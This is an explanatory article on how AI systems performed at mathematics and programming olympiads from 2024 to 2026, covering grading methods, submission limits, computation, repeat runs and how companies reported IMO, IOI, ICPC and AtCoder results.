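Both the number of submissions and the feedback on each one affect a system's score. NVIDIA's IOI 2026 system worked in five rounds of ten submissions. After each round, the model received its score on every subtask, along with three of the earlier programs, and wrote new candidates. On IOI 2025, a general version of the system averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five, partly because it had more submissions by then. At the ICPC, where judges report only a pass or a fail, the average rose from 9.0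 problems to 9.6 out of 12. Human contestants at the IOI get the same feedback and the same 50 submissions, but they have to write each program themselves.

People prepared all of these systems in advance. OpenAI tuned o1-ioi on earlier olympiads, and NVIDIA used IOI 2025 as practice for 2026. This seems fair, since contestants also train on old problems. Help during the contest, such as a person picking the most convincing proof, would change what the score measures. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's entry in the 2025 AtCoder Heuristic final ran for ten hours without human help. NVIDIA's IOI 2026 entry was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

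Unreported failures can also make a system look stronger than it is. If a system has a 20% chance of beating the best contestant in any one run, a developer who makes five runs and reports only the best has a 67% chance of announcing a win. NVIDIA published its repeat runs. Its live run at IOI 2026 scored 535.4, against the top contestant's 498.27. Five later runs of the standard version averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest was slightly below the top contestant's score.

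OpenAI described its conditions for IMO 2025 in a statement that programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) covers OpenAI's 2025 IOI entry. The table lists these and the other main entries. A dash marks a condition that the sources named in this section do not cover.

| Entry | Time | Tools and internet | Attempts and selection | Total computation | Repeat runs |
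|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, IMO 2025 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | No tools, no internet | – | Undisclosed | – |
| OpenAI, IOI 2025 | Same limit as contestants | – | Several general models; another model and a simple rule chose; 50 submissions per problem | Undisclosed | – |
| Samadi and colleagues, IOI 2025 problems, after the contest | – | Ran its own tests | 5,000 programs per subtask; clusters and tournament; 50 submissions per problem | 14.6 billion tokens | Five with fewer programs, one at full size |
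| OpenAI, AtCoder Heuristic final 2025 | Ten hours | Same conditions as finalists | No human help | Undisclosed | – |
| OpenAI, ICPC World Finals 2025 | Five hours | – | Several general models; nine submissions on the hardest problem | Undisclosed | – |
| OpenAI, AtCoder Algorithm final 2026 | Live, alongside finalists | No internet | One model with a small program to scale up computation | Undisclosed | – |
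| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | Two sessions of five hours | Ran its own tests, no internet | Up to 1,800 programs per problem in five rounds; 50 submissions per problem | Up to 760 processors; no token count | One live run, five later runs of the standard version |

### The objection that a new format changes the medal

In July 2025, after OpenAI announced a gold-level score on the IMO problems, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity. He argued that results can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a system gets and on how its developers report them. As an illustration, he imagined a team leader who changes the rules for six IMO students. The leader might allow several days per problem, let the students work together, or submit only the best of their solutions, and might quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough.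 Students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules could reach gold under some of these changes.

In "best-of-n" methods, a model writes several solutions and submits the one it grades highest. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician compares this to several students working separately and then handing in their best answer. If each of six students has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. The group gets the full benefit if it can tell which solution is right.

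Others objected to the lack of outside control. IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including the amount of computation. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) called for tests with published parameters, set by an arbiter outside the AI companies. It also rejected claims that the IMO had "officially graded" AI solutions, since consulting one or two graders differs from marking through the olympiad's own channels. In the forum thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a commenter said OpenAI was not among the companies that had cooperated with the IMO on testing, though this is second-hand.

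The programming results support Tao, since in two cases the medal depended on the format as well as the model. One open-weight model scored well below the gold threshold with 50 programs per subtask and above it with 5,000. o1-ioi moved from the middle of the field to gold level when the submission limit rose.

A correct solution is still correct despite this objection. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter to the claim that a system can solve olympiad problems within the contest's time limit, but it matters a great deal to the claim that a model reasons better than a contestant, who made one attempt with one brain. The phrase "gold medal" suggests both claims, but a parallel entry supports only the first.

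OpenAI replied that it had followed the contestants' rules at the IMO, with the same sessions and no tools or internet. Three former medallists graded each proof independently, and the scores became final once all three agreed. This addresses the concern about time and tools, but not those about parallel attempts, total computation or unreported runs. The company also arranged its own grading.

A second reply is that the systems around the models have become simpler. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replaced its hand-built 2024 pipeline with a simpler one at IOI 2025 and used models with no special training for the contest. The model therefore needs less human engineering, but the system can still use a very large number of attempts.

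### Public models on the Vals AI board

The strongest reply comes from tests that outsiders run on public models at a known price. One is *IOI*, a leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Each model works on an IOI problem in an isolated workspace with a C++ compiler, the problem statement, a sample grader and one sample test. It has no internet access and gets no score during the attempt. Vals AI then grades the one program left in the workspace against the official tests. IOI contestants have it easier in this respect because they see their score after each of up to 50 submissions.

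As of 12 October 2026, two models had scored 100% on all 18 problems from three olympiads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged $5.31 and about 24 minutes per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $6.50 and about 32 minutes. At those averages, six problems would cost about $32 with Argon and $39 with Astra, and either model could work through a day's three problems one after another in under two hours.

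The prices also limit how much hidden searching the models could have done to get their scores. Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so $6.50 buys at most 130,000. Argon's output costs $20 per million, so $5.31 buys at most about 265,000. Samadi and colleagues used about 2.4 billion tokens per problem. These limits assume that the bill covers everything the model generated, but a provider could run extra attempts without charging for them. Even so, the prices suggest that gold-level scores no longer need thousands of parallel attempts.

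Vals AI uses problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026 to check whether models had seen them before. The 2024 and 2025 problems were already public when developers trained the newest models, so full marks on them could partly reflect memory. IOI 2026 ran from 9 to 15 August, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Vals AI states that the 2026 problems came out after the models on the board had been trained, and specifically that Astra's training cutoff was before the contest. Astra, Argon and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, all scored 100% on the 2026 set.

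Many other models did worse on the newer problems. The average across 40 models was 60.78% for 2024, 56.39% for 2025 and 52.88% for 2026. The models may have remembered older problems, or the newer ones may have been harder. The gold thresholds in 2024 and 2026 were almost the same, at about 360 and 361 points, so the problems were probably about as hard for people in both years. The 2025 threshold was much higher, at 438, yet the models averaged less than in 2024. This pattern is consistent with some familiarity with the 2024 problems, but medal thresholds are a crude measure of difficulty, and a problem that is easy for people can be hard for a model.

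## Mathematics olympiads, 2024 to 2026

An IMO solution is a written proof that a grader has to read, whereas a program can grade an IOI submission in seconds. The credibility of an AI result at the IMO therefore depends partly on who graded it. So far the graders have included the olympiad's own markers, former medallists chosen by a company, and other AI models.

### How the IMO marks a proof

Each problem has its own team of markers, called coordinators, who try the problem themselves and then write a marking scheme that sets how many of the 7 points each kind of partial progress earns. After the exam, the coordinators and the leader of each national team read that team's scripts separately, then meet to agree on the scores. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025), who coordinated at both contests, repeats a joke comparing the leaders to defence attorneys and the coordinators to prosecutors,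 but says the meetings are much friendlier than that.

An incomplete proof earns very few marks. In one 2024 problem, a snail called Turbo must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the top, and contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

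The answer is three. On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. If that monster is not at the edge of the grid, he can go down the column to its left or right as far as the third row, then step sideways to the square below the monster. He can then go straight down, because that column has no other monster. The third row has only one monster, which can block only one of the two routes, so one of the next two attempts must succeed.

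A full solution must also handle a monster at the edge, which takes a longer argument, and prove that two attempts are not enough. The marking scheme gave 1 point for the idea behind the easier case. Most scripts that vEnhance read scored 0, 1 or 7.

IMO medals depend on how contestants score relative to one another. Under principles that *IMO medal boundaries* traces back at least to 1984, at most half of the contestants should win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 if possible, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The gold cut-off varies widely from year to year. In IMO's *Results*, it is 24 points for 2021, 35 for 2025 and a perfect 42 for 1987.

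### 2024: proofs in a formal language

Google DeepMind ran two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the 2024 IMO problems. Together they solved four of the six and scored 28 points, one below the gold cut-off. Of the 609 contestants, 58 scored higher and won gold. The same score would have won gold in 2021 but only just silver in 2025.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. A human reader accepts that *n*² + *n* is always even once shown that it equals *n*(*n* + 1), but a Lean proof has to include both the factorisation and a reason why one of two neighbouring whole numbers is even. AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of AlphaGeometry 2, paired a language model with a symbolic engine, which derives geometric facts by fixed rules.

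Lean's automatic proof checking can supply a reward for training. A system can attempt a statement many times and train on the proofs that pass, without a person reading any. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, write that these systems relied heavily on such checks, both to generate large training sets and to search among the many possible next steps in a hard proof. Search was a large part of the method in 2024, when, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, DeepMind combined a pretrained language model with elements of classic search algorithms.

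Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and then translate the systems' proofs back. Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledged a year later, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that the computation took two to three days, at least five times the nine hours contestants get. The score shows that the systems could solve four olympiad problems, which was new, but not where they would have finished among the students under exam conditions.

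### 2025: written proofs within the time limit

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems worked from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contest's time limit.

Google's system was a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. Google trained it further with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. Google also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

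OpenAI presented its model as experimental and general-purpose. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post in which Alexander Wei, a research scientist at the company, denied that the result came from "narrow, task-specific methodology". His colleague Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system had also produced OpenAI's new general agent and its entry in the AtCoder heuristic contest, according to The Decoder. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces another part of the post, where Wei points out that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify. Checking only the final answer, as DeepSeek did for mathematics in training, is not enough to verify such proofs.

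IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score in a statement on Google's page and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. Three former medallists who were not acting as IMO coordinators marked OpenAI's solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two results. Willison concluded that Google had taken part officially and OpenAI had not.

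Even the AI entries that were officially marked did not get the full marking process that students get. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a student's marks come from a confidential scheme, the leader's arguments, and discussion among coordinators to keep the standard the same for everyone. No formal rules governed AI participation that year. The post also notes that the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero, while a company whose model did badly could say nothing. According to Google's own page, the IMO reviewed the answers but not the system or process behind them. Scientific American reports Dolinar's warning that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including whether humans had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. These are good reasons to doubt how the companies obtained the proofs, but they matter less for the proofs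 themselves, which both companies put online for mathematicians to check.

Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored above the two models' 35 points, 46 scored the same and 558 scored lower. These counts follow from IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, in which everyone with 35 points shares rank 27 and everyone with 34 shares rank 73. Scientific American also counts 26 students ahead of OpenAI's model, and five with a perfect 42.

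The IMO lists 72 gold medals, which matches the 72 students who scored 35 or more. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) instead reported 67. Gold for one contestant in twelve would have meant about 52 medals, but 46 students tied on 35, so the cut-off could produce only 72 or 26. If the cut-off had been one point higher, both models' scores would have been silver-level.

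### Problem 6

Both models earned the full 7 points on each of the first five problems and none on the sixth. Many students had the same scores, including all three gold medallists on one national team. According to Willison, only six contestants earned full marks on Problem 6, 55 earned partial marks, and the remaining 569 earned none.

In the problem, Matilda lays rectangular tiles on a grid of 2,025 rows and 2,025 columns, along the grid lines and without overlaps. She must leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

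The fewest tiles Matilda can use is 2,112. The obvious plan, which leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills the triangles on either side with strips one square wide, takes 2,024 strips in each triangle, or 4,048 tiles. A four-by-four grid shows how to use fewer. The diagonal plan takes six tiles there, but Matilda needs only five if she leaves uncovered the second square of the first row, the fourth of the second, the first of the third and the third of the fourth. She can then put one two-by-two tile in the middle and four dominoes around the edge. A more elaborate version of this pinwheel pattern covers the full grid with 2,112 tiles. Contestants had to find that arrangement and then do the harder part, proving that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles.

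As far as vEnhance knew in July 2025, models could not even find the arrangement. He thought the other five problems "surprisingly accessible". Contestants ranked from about 9th to 90th had essentially solved all five, and he had written out a solution to Problem 3 within an hour, although he normally counts himself lucky to solve a problem in that position within 4.5 hours. Because the exam had five problems that dozens of students could solve and one that hardly anyone could, a score of 35 gives little indication of how the models would have done on problems of intermediate difficulty.

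Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes a similar argument from the record of earlier models. The five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI had already managed, and Problem 6 was much harder. No model did well at first on the USAMO, the United States olympiad, held in March 2025. By the time *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* appeared, shortly before the IMO, the best general models could solve two of the six USAMO problems. Deep Think later solved a harder one, and Epoch AI's writer regards its IMO score as realising potential that public models already had.

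This is close to the sharpening view of reinforcement learning, and it is a reasonable reading of the five solved problems.

*MathArena* (2025) tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data, and has covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. On the IMO 2025 paper, the best public models scored slightly under 40%, or less than 17 of the 42 points. The cut-off for a bronze medal was 19, and the contestants averaged about 44%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models released before the contest, counting the best of four attempts, according to Epoch AI. xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%, or 5 points, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Problem 3 was the only one that any public model solved consistently.

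In the summer of 2025, a publicly available model performed slightly worse than the average IMO contestant, while unreleased systems from two companies performed as well as students in the top 12%.

### Shanghai, 2026

The 2026 olympiad, in Shanghai, had 666 contestants. Seven of them scored 42, and the gold cut-off was 29.

NVIDIA entered officially, and Moshkov and colleagues document its system in much more detail than anyone did for the 2025 entries. It used three versions of the company's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, without a proof checker, other tools or internet access. One was the public release. The researchers trained the second further on 414,890 worked examples, more than two-thirds of which were judgments of proofs or checks on such judgments. They trained the third further by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems, keeping only those that the model had solved in one, two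 or three out of four attempts, because it would have learned nothing from problems it always solved or always failed. Since the proofs were in ordinary prose, other models had to judge them and supply the reward.

During the contest, the three versions wrote 384 proofs for each problem, following eight sets of instructions. Two of the versions then gave sixteen judgments on every proof, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete all sixteen times. If none passed, the system sent back up to 16 of the best proofs with the criticisms to produce 192 revised ones, repeating this for at most eight rounds. Finally, all three versions marked the surviving proofs on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

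The official IMO graders gave it 30 points, with full marks for the first two problems of each day and one point for the last problem of each day (Problems 3 and 6). It finished the four complete proofs within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions and made no further improvement in the remaining time. The run used about 4,800 processor-hours and 2.31 billion tokens, roughly a sixth of the tokens that Samadi and colleagues needed for the IOI 2025 problems.

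At the time limit, both the system's verifier and a separate panel of models put the total at about 32, which was slightly too high. Moshkov and colleagues trace the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6, where the models credited arguments that the official graders thought worth one point. Sixteen favourable judgments are much weaker evidence when the judges are likely to make the same mistake. The system kept running after the contest and never improved on Problem 3, but 8 hours and 25 minutes into the search it produced a better attempt at Problem 6. A panel of mathematicians gave that proof 4 points out of 7, unofficially and without the IMO's marking scheme.

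Two Chinese companies claimed full marks. Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network known in English as RedNote, announced 42 points for dots-note-3.0, which Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes as the lightest of the company's three new models. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia. According to an AFP report in The Standard, companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, when solutions could already have been in circulation, and had to submit within a set time. Xiaohongshu said it had prohibited human intervention and submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

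Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article, states that the IMO's official process marked both entries. That is plausible because official graders certainly marked NVIDIA's entry at the same contest. But AFP's report quotes the companies about the two scores and nobody from the IMO, whereas Google published a confirmation from the IMO's president with its own claim in 2025. The two companies' claims are probably true, but they have weaker public support than Google's.

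Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the exam to four systems and that all four scored 42. The systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose model is Kimi K3. The IMO was not involved, and Jurnalul reports that agents built on Anthropic's own model, Claude, marked the answers. NVIDIA's experience is a reason for caution, because its model judges were too generous on the two problems that kept it from a perfect score.

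*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which five models tried all six problems through their makers' web pages, through their makers' coding agents, and through AutoFyn, a program that manages a model's work over a long task. The problems came out after every model's training had ended. A proof earned 7 only if the argument was complete, and 0 if it left out any step that the rest depended on. A frontier model other than the one that wrote the proofs checked them, and three past IMO medallists reviewed those checks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems with AutoFyn and with Anthropic's agent.

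The surrounding software made a large difference to weaker models' scores. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, lifting it above the gold cut-off. The software made no difference on Problem 3, which models below the frontier failed to solve in all eighteen runs. This matches NVIDIA's result on the same problem and suggests that Problem 3 separated gold-level systems from perfect ones.

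A far cheaper run matched NVIDIA's score. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-agent company Cline, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents. Cline's graders had a rubric and reference solutions and did not know which of eight models had written each proof. Either the smaller model needs far less computation than NVIDIA's system to reach 30, or Cline's graders were more lenient than the IMO's, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which. Cline warns that small changes in the prompt or the number of retries can affect a model's score.

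The sixth set of results is for formal versions of the 2026 problems. The system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) solved all six, both with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and with Kimi K3. As in 2024, the system started from problems already translated into formal language, in this case by Axiom Math. It also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formal versions of problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. These are past problems, so they are weaker evidence than new olympiad problems.

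| System, IMO 2026 | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 points | Official IMO graders |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 points | The IMO's organisers, by the company's account |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 points | The IMO's official process, according to Jurnalul |
| Four systems run by Deedy Das | 42 points each | Agents built on Claude, according to Jurnalul |
| Claude Fable 5 in *AutoFyn Technical Report* | All six problems complete | Another frontier model, with three past medallists reviewing its checks |
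| GLM 5.2 with AutoFyn | 32.0 points on average | As above |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 points | Cline's graders, who did not know which model wrote each proof |
| GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* | Six of six | A solved-or-unsolved rule, on formal statements |

### Level with the best contestants

In 2025, five contestants scored 42 points at the IMO, while the models scored 35. In 2026, a model with the maximum of 42 would share first place with the seven students in Shanghai who also got full marks, because the IMO ranks people by points alone. The 46 students who scored 35 in 2025 shared a rank for the same reason. NVIDIA's system finished its four complete proofs early in each session, which earned no credit under IMO rules but would have counted at the ICPC.

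Six problems are also too few to show how reliable a system is. A system with an independent 90% chance of solving each problem gets all six right 53% of the time. When several companies enter and each has a good chance, at least one perfect score is nearly certain, and the system that gets it may not be the best. Similarly, seven students scored 42 this time, and the results don't show which of them is the strongest mathematician or how much harder a paper each could have managed.

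## Programming contests with a fixed set of problems

At a programming contest, a computer runs every entrant's programs on the same tests, so scores don't depend on who does the grading, as they partly do for proofs at the IMO. Between the summer of 2025 and August 2026, AI systems attempted four contests of this kind, and the best system's rank rose from sixth to first. However, the contests vary in the strength of the human field and in how the organisers supervise the AI systems.

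### How a judge scores a program

A contest problem describes the input a program will receive, the input's maximum size, and the time and memory the program may use. Entrants submit source code. An automated judge compiles the code and runs it on hidden tests, which are inputs the organisers prepared. A submission fails a test if it gives a wrong answer, crashes or exceeds a limit.

The time limit is often what makes a problem hard. Suppose a program must find the two closest numbers in a list of 200,000. Comparing every pair takes about 20 billion steps, or 20 seconds on a machine that does a billion steps a second. Sorting the list first puts the two closest numbers next to each other, and sorting takes only about 3.5 million steps. Both programs are correct, but a judge with a two-second limit accepts only the one that sorts.

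A wrong program can pass every test if none of them exposes its mistake. In the team diary *IOI 2026* (Zhong, 2026), a Swiss medallist complained of weak tests on one of that year's tasks. The diary describes three kinds of task. In an ordinary task, the program reads an input and prints an answer. In an interactive task, it exchanges messages with the judge, for example to discover a secret tree (a branching network) by asking questions about it. In an output-only task, contestants get the inputs in advance and hand in the answers.

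At the IOI, a failed submission carries no penalty but uses up one of the 50 allowed. AtCoder and the ICPC both break ties by time, but they calculate it differently. If an entrant solves three problems after 20, 50 and 180 minutes, with one rejected attempt on the last, the ICPC adds the three times and a 20-minute penalty, for a total of 270 minutes. Under the rules on AtCoder's contest page, the total is the time at which the entrant reached the final score plus five minutes for each incorrect attempt, or 185 minutes.

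### IOI 2025

In 2025, 330 school students competed at the IOI. OpenAI's system took part in an online track, under the students' limits on time and submissions, and scored 533.29 out of 600. Only five students scored higher. According to OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu, the system ranked first among the AI entrants.

Samadi and colleagues list the score on each problem for OpenAI's system, the winner, the highest-scoring silver medallist, and their own open-weight system, which they ran after the contest.

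| Entrant | Souvenirs | Triple Peaks | World Map | Festival | Migrations | Obstacles for a Llama | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hengxi Liu, winner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.23 | 100 | 591.23 |
| OpenAI | 100 | 75.29 | 93 | 100 | 65 | 100 | 533.29 |
| Samadi and colleagues | 100 | 87.66 | 72 | 82 | 22.09 | 83 | 446.75 |
| Maxim Tsoy, highest silver | 100 | 44.83 | 100 | 82 | 72.89 | 37 | 436.72 |

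OpenAI's system lost 35 points on Migrations, more than half of its total loss. Liu also lost his only points there, so the problem was hard for everyone, but Tsoy, who missed a gold medal, scored almost eight points more on it than the system did. Full marks on Migrations would have raised the system's total to 568.29, still 23 points behind Liu, because it also lost 24.71 points on Triple Peaks and 7 on World Map.

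Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said that the strongest general model in the system was the one behind the company's IMO result, and that OpenAI used it unchanged, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). A single model therefore reached gold level in both subjects. In the programming contest, it scored higher than about 98% of a very strong field of school students, but the best contestant finished 58 points ahead.

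### ICPC World Finals 2025

A month later, on 4 September 2025, 139 university teams competed on twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals in Baku. Only the top four won gold.

St. Petersburg State University finished first on the final scoreboard with eleven problems solved (ICPC, 2025). It solved the last one, Problem G, on its third attempt, in the 298th of the contest's 300 minutes. Without that solution, the team would have had ten problems and 1,140 penalty minutes, placing it just behind the University of Tokyo, which solved ten with 1,116 penalty minutes.

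OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an unreleased experimental model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 produced correct answers to eleven problems, and the experimental model solved the remaining one (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). Willison quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, who said that the system's first submission was correct on eleven problems and its ninth on the hardest. The system therefore made 20 submissions for twelve problems, while the St. Petersburg team made 21 for eleven, so it did not succeed by submitting an unusually large number of programs. The eight rejected programs added 160 penalty minutes, which made no difference because nobody else solved all twelve.

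OpenAI says the system received the problems in the same PDF files as the teams and submitted its solutions to an official ICPC judge during the contest. Willison notes that it could run code but had no internet access. These conditions resemble a real entry more closely than a test on published problems does.

The Decoder later wrote that the experimental model solved the hardest problem, which no human team managed. No team solved all twelve problems, but the scoreboard shows that at least two teams solved each problem except Problem C, so the claim can be true only if the hardest problem was Problem C.

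Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their work based on all the attempts so far. The system solved ten problems, eight within 45 minutes and the other two within three hours.

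Google gives Gemini's total time as 677 minutes. This is the sum of its solving times, like a team's penalty time, which is why it is more than twice the length of the contest. Gemini solved its ten problems within three hours. Tokyo's ten solving times add up to 1,096 minutes, and a rejected attempt on Problem J raises its total to 1,116. Gemini's lower total would have placed it second, between St. Petersburg and Tokyo.

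Google notes that the best human and AI solutions together would have covered all twelve problems, so human teams must have solved the two that Gemini missed. OpenAI's system beat the best student team overall, whereas Gemini beat it only on Problem C. Google also reports that a similar model reaches gold level on the 2023 and 2024 finals and matches the world's top 20 competitive programmers. This internal result deserves less weight than the live entry because the problems had been public for a year or more. For the live entry, ICPC confirmed only that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted, and did not validate the system or process that produced them.

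Much smaller systems have since reached similar scores on these problems. Ginsburg found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, solved a problem in a single attempt 69.6% of the time on average. At that rate, it would solve about 8.4 of the twelve problems with one attempt at each. Solving nine earned gold in Baku. NVIDIA's smaller contest model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, averaged 9.4 problems after five rounds of submissions and feedback. The problems had been public for about a year by then. NVIDIA removed them from its own contest training data but had no control over DeepSeek's.

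Nobody has yet repeated the live test. The next ICPC championship, still called the 2026 World Finals, is now scheduled for 4 to 9 April 2027 in Dubai.

### Problem C

The task in Problem C was to send liquid through a network of connected ducts so that it fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings and a program cannot try them all.

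The slowest reservoir decides how long the job takes. For reservoirs of equal size, the aim is to make the smallest flow into any of them as large as possible. This is awkward to do directly, because sending more liquid to one reservoir usually takes it from another. Gemini's program gave each reservoir a priority instead, a number that sets how much a litre delivered there is worth. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the flows into the reservoirs, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their priorities, which add up to 1, the program looked for the setting that maximises

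*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

The problem is much easier when the priorities are fixed. A program can solve it by dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers for larger parts. Here the program can start at the reservoirs and work back through the network, finding the most valuable place to send liquid from each junction.

The program must still choose the priorities. The weighted total is an average of the flows, so it is never below the smallest one. For any priorities, the best weighted total is therefore at least as large as the best smallest flow that the network allows. By the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, the two are equal for the priorities that make the best weighted total as small as possible, so the program can search for those priorities.

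Suppose there are two reservoirs. Sending all the liquid to the first fills it at 6 litres a minute, sending it all to the second fills that one at 3, and partly open ducts allow any mixture. If a share *t* goes to the first, the flows are 6*t* and 3(1 − *t*). The smaller flow is largest when they are equal, at *t* = 1/3, and each reservoir then gets 2 litres a minute. We can get the same answer by giving the first reservoir priority *w* and the second 1 − *w*. The best weighted total is then the larger of 6*w* and 3(1 − *w*). It is 3 when *w* = 1/2 and 2.25 when *w* = 1/4, and its lowest value is 2, when *w* = 1/3.

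The best weighted total is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities, so a program can find its minimum by ternary search. Each round evaluates two points that divide the range into thirds, then discards the outer third next to the higher point, because the minimum cannot be there. Forty rounds shrink the range by a factor of about ten million. With three reservoirs there are two priorities to choose, so each evaluation for one requires a complete search over the other. Each search takes 80 evaluations, so the nested searches run the dynamic program 6,400 times, which is feasible if each run is fast.

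Strong contestants know minimax arguments and ternary search, so the hard part of Problem C was seeing that they could be applied to a problem about ducts. Gemini's system solved the problem within the first half hour. Only four of the 139 teams submitted a program for it, once each, and all four programs failed. Teams earn as much for an easy problem as for a hard one, so most had good reason to spend their five hours on other problems. The result is strong evidence that the system found the idea faster than any team did under contest conditions. It is weaker evidence that no student could have solved the problem given a day. ICPC's judges had solved it before the contest.

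### AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026

The Algorithm division of the AtCoder finals, with twelve invited finalists and no age limit, was a harder test of the best-contestant standard. OpenAI did not compete in it in 2025. Its models were not yet good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In July 2026, AtCoder staged an exhibition match between the finalists and an OpenAI system, with seven hours for five tasks. AtCoder offered a Humanity Prevails Award of 600,000 yen to a finalist who beat the system and came first.

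AtCoder's contest page lists problems A and B at 900 points each, C at 1,500, and D and E at 2,500 each. The system won with 8,300 points, and the runner-up, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. According to The Decoder, no finalist solved C or E, so tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

A human contestant solved D, one of the two tasks that observers had considered exceptionally hard. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's system in the 2025 Heuristic final, said during the match that AtCoder's finals favour tasks that need a lot of thought but are fairly easy to program, and that D and E were unusually hard even by that standard. After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at both, and no finalist had solved more than one task. The system solved D after about three hours and E later in the contest.

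Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, appeared on the livestream while E was still unsolved. He had expected the system to solve everything, and he called the contest's course pretty unexpected. He said D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problems the team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every task in under an hour, as it did with A, B and C this time. He added that the company's systems could not have solved most of these tasks six months earlier. The system solved E shortly after he left the stream.

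The system won by 4,000 points, but its victory depended on D. With only A, B and C, it would have had 3,300 points, a thousand fewer than tour1st. Solving D brought it to 5,800, enough to win without E. Psyho thought the long struggle marked a change, because earlier systems had either found a solution quickly or made no progress at all. A system that can work productively for three hours is a stronger opponent on hard problems than one that can only find solutions quickly.

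The system solved problem C quickly, but none of the twelve finalists solved it, even though it was worth 1,000 fewer points than D. The points reflect how hard the organisers expected each problem to be for people, which seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for the model.

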